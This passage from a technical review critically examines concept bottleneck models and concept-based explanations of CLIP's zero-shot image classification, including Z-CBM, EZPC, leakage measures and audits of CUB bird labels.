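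Trained bottlenecks have kept improving since then. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert a frozen image classifier into a bottleneck without CLIP and derive the class layer without supervision. They tested this on more than 40 classifiers and report higher accuracy than supervised CLIP-based bottlenecks. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a bottleneck by adding concepts one at a time from a pool, such as the units of a sparse autoencoder, each time choosing the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's current mistakes. It uses fewer concepts than earlier annotation-free models, but a new task still needs a new selection and new training.

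### Looking up concepts for each image

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, do without training on the task. Their method, Z-CBM, uses a bank of about five million noun phrases taken from the captions of four public image collections. It labels an image in three steps:

1. Retrieve the 2,048 phrases whose text embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding v.
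2. Find weights w that make the weighted sum Fw close to v, where the columns of F are the phrase embeddings. This is the same kind of penalised regression as in SpLiCE, except that weights may be negative.
3. Choose the class name whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the rebuilt vector Fw.

The third step makes new classes free. If fⱼ is the embedding of phrase j and t is that of a class name, the class's score is proportional to

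Σⱼ wⱼ (fⱼ · t)

so the link between a phrase and a class is simply the similarity of two texts. CLIP can compute that for any class name.

Z-CBM correctly identified the breed in a photograph of a West Highland white terrier in clothes. The concepts with the largest weights were "maltese dog terrier" (negative, 0.43), "beige blanket coat" (0.41), "white wheaten dog" (0.39) and "modern sofa" (0.27). LF-CBM labelled the same picture "pajamas", and the concept that contributed most was "bath robe".

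With a ViT-B/32 model, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet for Z-CBM and 61.9% for ordinary zero-shot CLIP. LF-CBM reached only 58.0% with the same encoder, although it had trained on ImageNet. Over 12 datasets, Z-CBM averaged 54.3% and CLIP 53.7%. They hadn't expected any gain, and suggest it arises because rebuilding the image from text embeddings reduces the modality gap. They found that this rebuilding roughly halved the distance between images and labels. Their explanation is plausible, because an offset shared by all images can favour the classes whose names have a larger dot product with it. But the gain doesn't hold for every larger model, as accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.3% with OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14.

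Z-CBM was more accurate with a larger concept bank. Its accuracy was 59.2% with about 4,000 concepts that GPT-3 had generated from ImageNet's class names, and 61.5% with 45,000 phrases from the captions of a single dataset. There is also some evidence that the concepts it retrieves are in the picture. On a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, Z-CBM got 60.5% of the concepts right using those attributes as its bank, compared with 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on the annotations.

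The explanations are longer than the examples suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty λ so that more than 10% of the retrieved phrases, over 200 per image, keep a non-zero weight. They also treat removing phrases that resemble class names as optional. A bank of five million phrases probably contains many of the class names, and a list headed by the class's own name would be a poor explanation.

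### One projection for all images

SpLiCE and Z-CBM both solve a new regression for every image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces EZPC, which instead learns one matrix that applies to any image and any class name.

The matrix A has one column aⱼ for each of m concepts. Multiplying an embedding by A gives its dot product with every column, and EZPC does this to the image embedding v and to each class embedding t. The score of a class is the dot product of the two results:

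score(v, t) = (vA) · (tA) = Σⱼ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ)

Each concept contributes one term, which is large when the image and the class name both activate that concept strongly. The explanation lists the ten concepts with the largest terms. Adding a new class requires only a text embedding.

Suppose there are two concepts, "feathers" and "metal". A photograph has activations of 0.6 for "feathers" and 0.2 for "metal", and the class "hen" has activations of 0.5 and 0.1. The score of "hen" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32, of which 0.30 comes from "feathers". If the class "airliner" has activations of 0.1 and 0.6, its score is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, so the photograph gets the label "hen".

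Training starts with A = Φ, where the columns of Φ are CLIP's text embeddings of the concepts' names. Two losses then pull in different directions:

- The matching loss is the average squared difference between the entries of A and those of Φ. It keeps each column near the embedding of its name.
- The reconstruction loss compares the softmax probabilities from EZPC's scores with those from CLIP's cosines, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It pushes EZPC to copy CLIP.

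The total loss is the matching loss plus λ times the reconstruction loss, with λ = 1 on most datasets and 5 on two. CLIP stays frozen, and the method rescales each column to length 1 after every pass through the data. Training needs images and a list of class names, but not the class of each image, because CLIP's outputs are the target.

The concepts come from LF-CBM's GPT-3 lists, which supply 4,751 for ImageNet. Using the raw concept embeddings as the projection without training (A = Φ) fails because they can't reproduce CLIP's similarities, according to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. The supplement reports an accuracy of 0.013 on the 80 ImageNet classes set aside for training and 0 on 20 others.

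The likely cause is the shared offset that SpLiCE subtracts and EZPC doesn't. The concept embeddings have an average cosine of 0.69 with each other, so their mean μ is a long vector. The score of each class therefore includes

4,751 · (v · μ)(t · μ)

which is probably much larger than everything else. As long as v · μ is positive, this part favours the class name closest to the average concept, whatever the picture shows. If every image got the same label, and that label was one of the 80 training classes, accuracy would be 1/80 ≈ 0.013 on those classes and 0 on the others. These are the numbers in the supplement.

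### Accuracy and speed

Ozdemir and colleagues split each dataset's classes 80/20 and trained A only on images from the larger part. At test time, each method chose from the labels in both parts. They report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen classes (S) and unseen classes (U), 2SU/(S + U), which is low if either accuracy is low. All methods used CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. The last column gives EZPC's fidelity, the share of images for which it chooses the same label as CLIP.

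| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC's agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 80.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 84.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 79.9% |

EZPC stays within about a point of CLIP on four of the five datasets but loses five points on the full ImageNet. It also works with other encoders. With a large SigLIP model on ImageNet-100, its harmonic mean was 0.878, compared with SigLIP's 0.880.

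The "unseen" classes aren't completely new to EZPC. GPT-3 wrote the concept lists from all the class names in each dataset, including those that Ozdemir and colleagues later held out, so the vocabulary contains concepts chosen for them. In a cleaner test, they trained the projection on ImageNet-100 with ImageNet's concepts and then applied it to other datasets. When choosing only among the new dataset's classes, EZPC reached 46.1% on CUB, compared with 47.1% for CLIP, and 36.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 38.7%. The projection does seem to work on new classes, though it scores 1 to 2.4 points below CLIP.

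The results for the other two methods need more caution. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE kept all of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with 512 words per image, while Ozdemir and colleagues ran it with default settings. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured 51.8% for both Z-CBM and CLIP on an earlier version of the CUB bird dataset, but in the table above Z-CBM falls far behind CLIP on birds. They tuned λ on ViT-B/32, and the same value may not suit a ResNet-50, though neither group tested this. Unlike the other two methods, EZPC also had the advantage of training on images from each dataset.

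EZPC is almost as fast as CLIP alone. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the full computation took 5.9 ms per image, compared with 5.8 ms for CLIP, 339 ms for SpLiCE and 542 ms for Z-CBM. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the difference to the regression and retrieval that SpLiCE and Z-CBM carry out for each image. Their breakdown only partly supports this, because the decomposition step took just 4.5 ms of SpLiCE's time and 98 ms of Z-CBM's. Even after adding CLIP's 5.8 ms, roughly 330 ms of SpLiCE's time remains unexplained in the paper. Yamaguchi and colleagues reported about 55 ms per image for Z-CBM on an older processor. EZPC's multiplication certainly takes less computation than a regression, but its speedups of 59 and 94 times over SpLiCE and Z-CBM probably reflect the software as much as the methods.

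### Faithful to which model?

Ozdemir and colleagues describe EZPC's explanations as "faithful to the model's decision process by construction". This is true of EZPC, because its terms add up exactly to its score. But they don't add up to CLIP's score, although the paper's title is about explaining CLIP's predictions.

On ImageNet-1k, EZPC chooses a different label from CLIP for 27.6% of images, so its explanations for those images don't explain CLIP's decisions. Similar accuracy can hide this disagreement. On CIFAR-100, the two models' harmonic means differ by only half a point, but they choose different labels for about one image in five. The supplement attributes the lower agreement on larger datasets to greater semantic ambiguity, which may be the reason.

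The supplement also reports very small KL divergences between the two models' probabilities, such as 0.000006 on ImageNet-100. These values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, and much harder to interpret than the agreement rate. The formula in the paper leaves out CLIP's scale of 100, and without it all labels get nearly equal probabilities. With 100 labels, swapping the scores of the top two when they differ by 0.03 changes the prediction but gives a divergence of only about 0.000009.

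Agreement on the label is also a weak requirement, because two models can label a picture "hen" for different reasons. Sammani and Deligiannis's objection to trained bottlenecks therefore applies to EZPC too, although less strongly, since EZPC learns to imitate CLIP's scores instead of fitting the true labels. Their broader claim that an explanation method which requires training can't be faithful to the original model goes too far, because a trained substitute that matched CLIP's scores on every input would be a good guide to those scores. Its named parts might still not correspond to anything in CLIP, and this is the larger problem for EZPC.

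### What ties an axis to its name?

EZPC's score can also be written as

score(v, t) = v · A · Aᵀ · tᵀ

with v and t as rows. The matrix A appears only as AAᵀ. As with CLIP's own coordinates, a rotation R makes no difference to the scores, because replacing A with AR gives

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = A · RRᵀ · Aᵀ = AAᵀ

The terms of the sum do change, however. Rotating the two axes of the earlier example by 45 degrees gives

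| | hen | airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes, "feathers" and "metal" | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18 |
| Rotated axes | 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32 | 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 |

The predictions are identical, but each rotated axis mixes feathers and metal, so keeping the old names would produce false explanations. EZPC's rule that each column has length 1 excludes some rotations but doesn't solve the problem, because exchanging two columns leaves all lengths and scores unchanged. A model with the labels "feathers" and "metal" swapped would therefore make the same predictions.

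The sign of an axis doesn't affect the score either, because (−aⱼ · v)(−aⱼ · t) = (aⱼ · v)(aⱼ · t). On the second rotated axis, for example, the picture and "hen" both have negative activations, so their product is positive. A concept that points away from both the image and the class can therefore appear in the list as if it were present in both. Some odd entries in the paper's explanations might have arisen this way, such as "a pack of dholes" (Asian wild dogs) for the cardinal, a red bird. Ozdemir and colleagues suspect that noise in CLIP's embeddings or gaps in the vocabulary caused these entries, and they don't report the signs of the activations.

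So neither accuracy nor agreement with CLIP is evidence that the names are right. If there are more concepts than coordinates in the embedding, we can even choose meaningless columns of A for which AAᵀ is the identity. EZPC's scores would then equal CLIP's exactly. The reconstruction loss would be at its minimum, and only the matching loss would penalise these columns.

The experiments show the same conflict between the two losses. Training on ImageNet-100 with the reconstruction loss alone gave a harmonic mean of 0.693, equal to CLIP's, while adding the matching loss lowered it to 0.682. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 increased the harmonic mean from 0.358 to 0.682, and raising λ to 10 gave 0.695. But at λ = 100, unrelated concepts appeared at the top of the explanations. Ozdemir and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly by looking at the lists of concepts, which is reasonable but makes the choice depend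 on how sensible the lists look to people.

The matching loss is meant to keep each learned axis close to the embedding of its concept name. After training on ImageNet-100, the average cosine between the two was 0.65, ranging from 0.56 to 0.82. The supplement presents this as evidence that the axes keep their meaning. But the average cosine between the embeddings of two different concept names was 0.69, so a learned axis is, on average, further from its own name than one name is from another.

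The names may still be right. The cosines are all close to 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so training may have moved all the columns in a similar way, perhaps to cancel the shared offset. Each axis could then still be closer to its own name than to any other. Counting the axes for which this holds would be a simple check, but the supplement doesn't include that count.

There is some direct evidence that the concepts match their names. The nine images with the highest activation for "large wings" show birds, and those for "large buildings" show architecture. Ozdemir and colleagues also made heatmaps for photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird. The point with the highest activation for "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of the images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few of the 4,751 concepts.

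Even when the names are correct, the list of top concepts can mislead readers about what is in the picture. Each concept's term depends on the class name as well as the image, so a strong association with the class can raise the rank of a concept that is barely present. For a picture of the sea, the top ten included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which was visible. For a picture of a male duck, labelled "drake", the top ten included "a croquet set".

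The list also covers only the chosen class. A concept that adds 0.03 to both "dog" and "wolf" has no effect on the choice between them, although it may well be at the top of the list. Explaining why the model chose "dog" over "wolf" requires the difference between the concept's contributions to the two scores, (v · aⱼ)((t_dog − t_wolf) · aⱼ). EZPC makes this easy to compute, but the paper's explanations don't show it.

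### Removing the largest terms

In their supplement, Ozdemir and colleagues present a removal test as evidence that CLIP uses the concepts causally. For 5,000 images from ImageNet-100, they subtracted the largest terms from a class's score and checked whether the predicted label changed.

| Terms removed | Average drop in score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
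| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| 10 at random | close to 0 | 1.4% |

The supplement concludes from the gap between 16.9% and 1.4% that CLIP uses these directions to make decisions, but the drop in score follows from arithmetic. If a score is a sum, subtracting its ten largest terms lowers it by exactly their total, and no other ten terms could lower it more. Ten random terms out of 4,751 are mostly small, so removing them has little effect.

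The same thing would happen with rotated axes, swapped names or meaningless columns, so the test can't distinguish a good set of concepts from a bad one. It also only subtracts terms from EZPC's score, without running CLIP on a changed input. A test of CLIP would have to change something CLIP uses, such as by removing the feathers from the picture or a direction from the embedding, and then measure CLIP's own score.

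Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a similar test on Z-CBM. On bird photographs, removing the concepts with the largest weights lowered accuracy faster than removing those with the smallest. We would expect this from a weighted sum, whatever the concepts are called. They also added attributes from the birds' human annotations and repeated the regression, which improved accuracy. The second result is more informative, because accuracy might not have improved if CLIP's embeddings of the attribute names had captured little of their meaning.

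The removal test shows how much of a prediction the displayed list accounts for. EZPC displays ten concepts, and removing their terms left the label unchanged for 83% of the images. The rest of the score is spread over many small terms. On average, 490 concepts per image had a term above 0.01, although the median was 190. According to the supplement, sparsity isn't necessary because a ranking is enough to identify the most influential concepts. A ranking does identify them, but for most images the top ten aren't needed for the label. SpLiCE, by contrast, produces short lists that leave out part of the embedding.

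### Concepts that both encoders share

Sammani and Deligiannis leave CLIP's zero-shot classifier unchanged and look for concepts that its two encoders share. Their method requires no training and uses 4,229 descriptions from GPT-3.5, such as "a long snout", without class names.

On the image side, the method first separates the most prominent patches from the rest by comparing all patch features with each other and splitting them into two groups with few links between them. It then divides the prominent patches into five parts, using either k-means clustering or principal component analysis (PCA). To describe a part, it draws a red circle around it to direct the encoder's attention there, and passes the marked image through CLIP. It averages the result with the results for versions in which everything outside the part is grey or blurred, then finds the descriptions that match best. A further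 step discourages different parts from getting the same description. Each part gets up to three descriptions, so an image has at most 15.

On the text side, the method takes the descriptions closest to the predicted class name. Concepts that appear in both lists are called "mutual". For a photograph of a bluetick coonhound, the mutual concepts describe the dog's long, wrinkled snout.

Sammani and Deligiannis measure the overlap using mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. They remove the image's descriptions one by one, starting with the most important, and take the area under the resulting curve as the strength of the shared knowledge. They tested 13 CLIP models: seven vision transformers, four ResNets and two ConvNeXts, a newer type of convolutional network. Among the vision transformers, the area rose with ImageNet accuracy, from 3.61 for the weakest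 model (61.7%) to 4.62 for the strongest (76.2%). The relationship doesn't hold across model types. A ConvNeXt with 71.2% accuracy had an area of 3.19, less than the weakest transformer's.

The mutual information itself is hard to interpret. The appendix gives every description in a list equal probability and spreads the joint probability evenly over the matches. With lists of length L₁ and L₂ and M matches, the definition becomes

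log L₁ + log L₂ − log M

which gets smaller as the number of shared concepts grows. For lists of 15 and 30 descriptions, one match gives 6.1 and eight matches give 4.0. (The last line of the appendix's derivation has a plus sign before the joint entropy, which contradicts the definition it starts from.) Sammani and Deligiannis do say that the area is the better measure of shared knowledge, and the area may behave more sensibly, since it also depends on how long the matches survive removal. But with a formula like this, the correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about what the encoders share.

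They also tested the image-side concepts by blurring the corresponding parts of the picture and recording CLIP's score. Unlike EZPC's removal test, this changes CLIP's input. They compared their concepts with three trained baselines that they had adapted from earlier methods. Their concepts did best on three of the four metrics. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 2.42 with k-means, against 2.92 for the best baseline. They did worse than two of the baselines on insertion, which starts from a degraded image and restores the most important parts first. Their better version scored 3.17, against 3.39 for the adapted version of LF-CBM and 3.36 for a second baseline.

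These tests assess the regions more than the words. Each description comes from a separate pass through the encoder with a circle drawn on the image, and the text-side list depends only on the predicted class name. A mutual concept therefore fits both part of the image and the label. CLIP may have used it, but the fit alone doesn't show that it did.

As a further check, Sammani and Deligiannis added the discovered descriptions to a classifier like Menon and Vondrick's, which already used descriptions. This raised its ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 3.75 points, with the largest gain for a big ResNet, from 68.5% to 72.2%. They took the new descriptions from ImageNet's validation images and measured accuracy on the same images. For each prediction, the method used images from the two classes most similar to the predicted one, and it added nothing for classes where this would have introduced noise.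 The gain suggests that the descriptions contain useful information about the classes, but new classes without example images might not benefit in the same way.

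## Does a concept classifier's accuracy show that it uses the concepts?

EZPC could copy CLIP's predictions even if its axes had the wrong names, and bottlenecks with a trained class layer have a related problem called leakage. A score for "feathers" is a real number, and its exact value can carry information about the class that has nothing to do with feathers. A model can therefore be accurate even when its concepts are irrelevant to the task.

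### How irrelevant concepts can give the right label

Suppose an image network describes each picture with two numbers, x and y, where x is larger than y for hens and smaller for airliners. A bottleneck is built from two concepts irrelevant to both classes, "jurisprudence" with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "fifth" with the direction (0.8, 0.6). The concept scores are 0.6x + 0.8y and 0.8x + 0.6y.

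| Picture | x, y | "jurisprudence" | "fifth" | "fifth" minus "jurisprudence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | +0.04 |
| Another hen | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| Airliner | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Another airliner | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.04 |

Neither score alone separates hens from airliners, but their difference is (x − y)/5, so a class layer with weights of 5 and −5 recovers x − y and labels all four pictures correctly. If we turned the scores into yes or no with a cut-off at 0.5, every picture would be marked as having both concepts, and the information about the class would be lost.

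The same thing happens with real embeddings. For an embedding v, the concept scores are Av, where each row of A is a concept's direction, and a linear probe's class scores are Wv. If A has as many independent rows as v has numbers, then some matrix U satisfies UA = W, and a class layer with weights U copies the probe exactly. For a CLIP embedding with 512 numbers, any 512 independent directions are enough, whatever they are named. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as its ResNet-50 has features (2,048). Its limit on non-zero weights per class gives some protection against this copying, because the class layer can't form every combination of concept scores.

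Fewer concepts can also be enough. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, rely on a known result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections roughly preserve the distances between examples. Classes that are far apart in the embedding therefore tend to stay apart in the scores. They define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

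where y is the class, c the true concept labels, ĉ the model's concept scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about the class. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true labels and another on the true labels plus the scores, and measure how much better the second one predicts. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved as they should, although a few were negative, which is impossible for real information.

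*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage one concept at a time and adds a penalty for it during training. This approach may largely miss leakage that can only be read from two scores together, as in the table above. The paper's model fine-tunes CLIP's encoders to classify illustrated news articles. Without the penalty, it reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a fine-tuned CLIP with no bottleneck, and the concepts it detected poorly leaked most. However, the "true" concept labels came from a larger CLIP model and a text encoder, so leakage was measured against those models' scores rather than human judgement.

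### Random strings and Roman law

One way to test whether the concepts matter is to replace them with meaningless ones. In an early version of this control, *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3 descriptions like those of Menon and Vondrick with random words and random strings of characters. CLIP's accuracy improved about as much as with the original descriptions. Each phrase still contained the class name, so the improvement wasn't leakage through concept scores. But the result meant that the higher accuracy with GPT-3's descriptions was no evidence that CLIP's labels depended on beaks or feathers.

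In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) ran the control on trained bottlenecks. They used one vocabulary of 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a bottleneck on ResNet-50 features reached more than 85% accuracy with either vocabulary, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe on the same features. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference to accuracy.

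Tapli and colleagues blame linearity. In LF-CBM and several later models, one matrix turns image features f(x) into concept scores and another turns the scores into classes, so the whole model computes

W_f · W_c · f(x) = W · f(x)

which is the form of an ordinary linear probe. They conclude that the concept layer is redundant. That is a bit too strong, because the collapse alone doesn't make the concepts irrelevant. With ten concepts and a hundred classes, the product could only use ten directions of the feature space, and it would matter a lot which ten. The concept layer stops restricting the classifier when the vocabulary is large and the class layer is free to combine it.

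This may be why words beat random directions in SpLiCE. SpLiCE used sums of only a few terms, and its class weights came from text, so it had no trained class layer that could extract information from random scores.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues propose adding a small non-linear network between the image features and the concept scores. The network is trained to reproduce the image-concept similarities given by SAIL, another vision-language model. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now matters. But they report about 82% accuracy with relevant concepts, which suggests that random strings still gave nearly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The network therefore reduced the leakage but didn't remove it. Some leakage is to be expected, since SAIL's similarities to thousands of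 strings are themselves projections of its image embedding.

They also propose a check that needs no training. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest similarity, turns their standardised scores into probabilities with a softmax, and computes the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of active concepts out of 100. On ImageNet-100, this is about 39 for GPT-3's concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. On the CUB bird photographs, it is 74 for the attributes that people annotated and 89 for Roman law, a much smaller difference. The measure can identify a very poor vocabulary before training, but concentrated scores can still be wrong. Because the check runs before training, it also can't show which concepts the finished classifier will use.

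Tapli and colleagues also train the class layer to imitate the linear probe, which raises accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 82.3% to 85.5%. This might work against their first change, because the probe has no concepts and the training therefore rewards any class information in the scores, including leaked information. They say their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

### Do the scores agree with human labels?

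Random vocabularies test whether the words matter to accuracy, but not whether a high score for "necktie" means the image contains a necktie. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked this in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, using three datasets with human or known concept labels. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the gender label from 39 other attributes. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts. All the models used each dataset's own vocabulary, so bad concept lists from a language model couldn't affect the comparison.

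The training labels from vision-language models were often poor. CLIP's labels had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 on Shapes3D, and 0.53 and 0.58 on CUB. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, did much better on CUB, with 0.97 and 0.90, but its precision on Shapes3D was only 0.18. The concepts in Shapes3D are simple colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly there because the artificial scenes were too unlike their training images.

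They then trained several bottlenecks and measured leakage in a different way. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then predict the class from the first ℓ concepts, once with the model's scores and once with the true labels. The gap at ℓ is how much better the model's scores do (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall). If the scores for nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class well, they must contain something extra. The final measure is

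LEAK = (average of the positive gaps) / (1 − average F1 with true labels)

with negative gaps counted as zero. Suppose there are two concepts, the true labels give F1 values of 0.2 and 0.6, and the model's scores give 0.5 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so LEAK is 0.25 / 0.6 ≈ 0.42.

The table compares a bottleneck trained on expert labels with LF-CBM and with VLG-CBM, a 2024 method by Srivastava, Yan and Weng that gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO. "Concept AUC" measures how well a model's scores rank images with a concept above images without it.

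| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

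LF-CBM predicts the class about as well as the expert-trained model on all three datasets, but its concept scores are far worse. Expert labels don't prevent leakage, since the expert-trained model has a LEAK of 0.41 on CelebA.

Some of these AUC values are strangely low. Debole and colleagues describe the AUC as the area under the ROC curve, for which random scores would get 0.5. A value such as 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank negative examples above positive ones, which seems unlikely for so many models. The numbers may come from a different measure or way of averaging. The large differences between models are still informative, but it's safer not to interpret the values themselves.

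The low LEAK values on CUB are also misleading. LF-CBM classifies species nearly as accurately as the expert-trained model while apparently getting most concepts wrong, so the class information must come from something other than correct concepts. An obvious source is the image network, which was already trained to recognise these species. LEAK does not detect this because it only counts cases where the model's concept scores identify the species better than the true concept labels do. In the usual version of CUB, each species has its own fixed list of concepts, so the true labels identify the species almost perfectly and the model's scores have almost no room to do better.

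Debole and colleagues' class scores on CUB were lower than those in the original papers on these methods. They suggest that the larger vocabularies in those papers let more class information leak through, even when the concepts mean nothing. They cite the VLG-CBM paper for this possibility and for the finding that leakage is lowest when each class uses few concepts. Both points fit the matrix argument above.

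### Where accuracy on birds comes from

CUB's fixed lists are a problem for measuring concept accuracy as well as for the LEAK measure. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the commonly used labels with the original annotations, in which one person described each photograph. The common version of the dataset replaces these annotations with a majority vote for each species, so a bird is labelled with its species' leg colour even when its legs are hidden. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a model that predicted exactly what each photograph showed would score about 82% on the usual benchmark. Standard bottlenecks score about 95%, which they can only do by recognising the species and predicting its typical features.

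Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts alone predict species. They trained three kinds of classifier on the concept labels for each photograph, without the images, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Standard concept models reach more than 70%. A difference this large needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that half of the accuracy is leakage, because the annotations contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit shades of colour that a model could legitimately use.

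Part of the accuracy of a concept embedding model (CEM) comes from information that its displayed concept scores leave out. The model displays one score per concept but passes a longer vector for each concept to its class layer. The CEM in the audit reached 76.9% accuracy, while a new class layer trained only on its displayed scores reached 69.7%. Training both on the per-photograph labels increased the difference to 15 points.

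The scores themselves get much of their class information from the wrong parts of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues compared networks that calculate each concept score from a single patch of the image, and trained a probe on the scores to predict the species:

| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
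| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Small patches also make some concepts, such as wing shape, harder to detect, so leakage doesn't explain all of this decline. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts gave clearer evidence of leakage. It raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, so the concept scores became more useful for identifying the species even though they described the bird less accurately.

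Even with small patches, the scores often depended on the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, the patch behind a head concept was near the head in 80% of cases, but the patch behind a body concept was near the body in only 18%. The model often used the head, which identifies the species well, to predict the colour of the belly. Training on per-photograph labels lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%.

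None of the audited models is based on CLIP, and all the results come from one dataset. But CLIP's global image embedding also mixes information from the whole picture, and Z-CBM and EZPC compute their concept scores from it, so they could have the same problem with body parts.

### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals has no entry for scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't identify reptiles reliably. It must either use information from the image that the concepts don't capture or accept lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers a leaky model that is accurate and explains part of its reasoning better than a leak-free one that explains just as little and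 is often wrong.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The part of the representation outside the named concepts, R, must contain the class information that the concepts lack (sufficiency). And the information about each concept must sit in a known component, so that a person can correct the concept without disturbing the rest (localisation). To encourage this, he adds a loss that replaces the model's concept scores with the true labels, leaves R alone, and penalises wrong class predictions. If the corrections really are localised, the lowest value this loss can reach is

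H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the class Y that remains when the concepts C are known, so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), the class information that R adds. The proof assumes localisation and doesn't establish it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

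His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares a leaky model, which has 500 extra unnamed units beside the concepts, with a model that has none and learns its class layer from true concept labels. The leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy and the other 47.6%, with nearly identical concept accuracy. Correcting the leaky model's concepts also improved it, which had not happened without the new loss. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five largest class weights for each species, about as many as two leak-free models with different random starts (4.5).

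This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the explanations can be trusted. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, while the 500 extra, unnamed units are unbounded, so a unit with a small weight can contribute more to a prediction than a concept with a large weight. Even if each unit contributes little, all 500 together could add up to a lot. The class layer is linear, so it would be easy to total the units' contributions to each prediction, but Espinosa Zarlenga compares the rankings of the weights instead. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the units' contribution is large.

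A network's response to corrections is also limited evidence that it uses the concepts. In another experiment, he applied the loss to an ordinary network with no concept training, and its predictions also improved when people set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values. He takes this as a sign that the loss makes those neurons represent the concepts, and they did become fairly good at predicting them. But the result also means that we can train a network to respond to inserted values, and that response doesn't show how the network reaches its predictions when nobody inserts anything.

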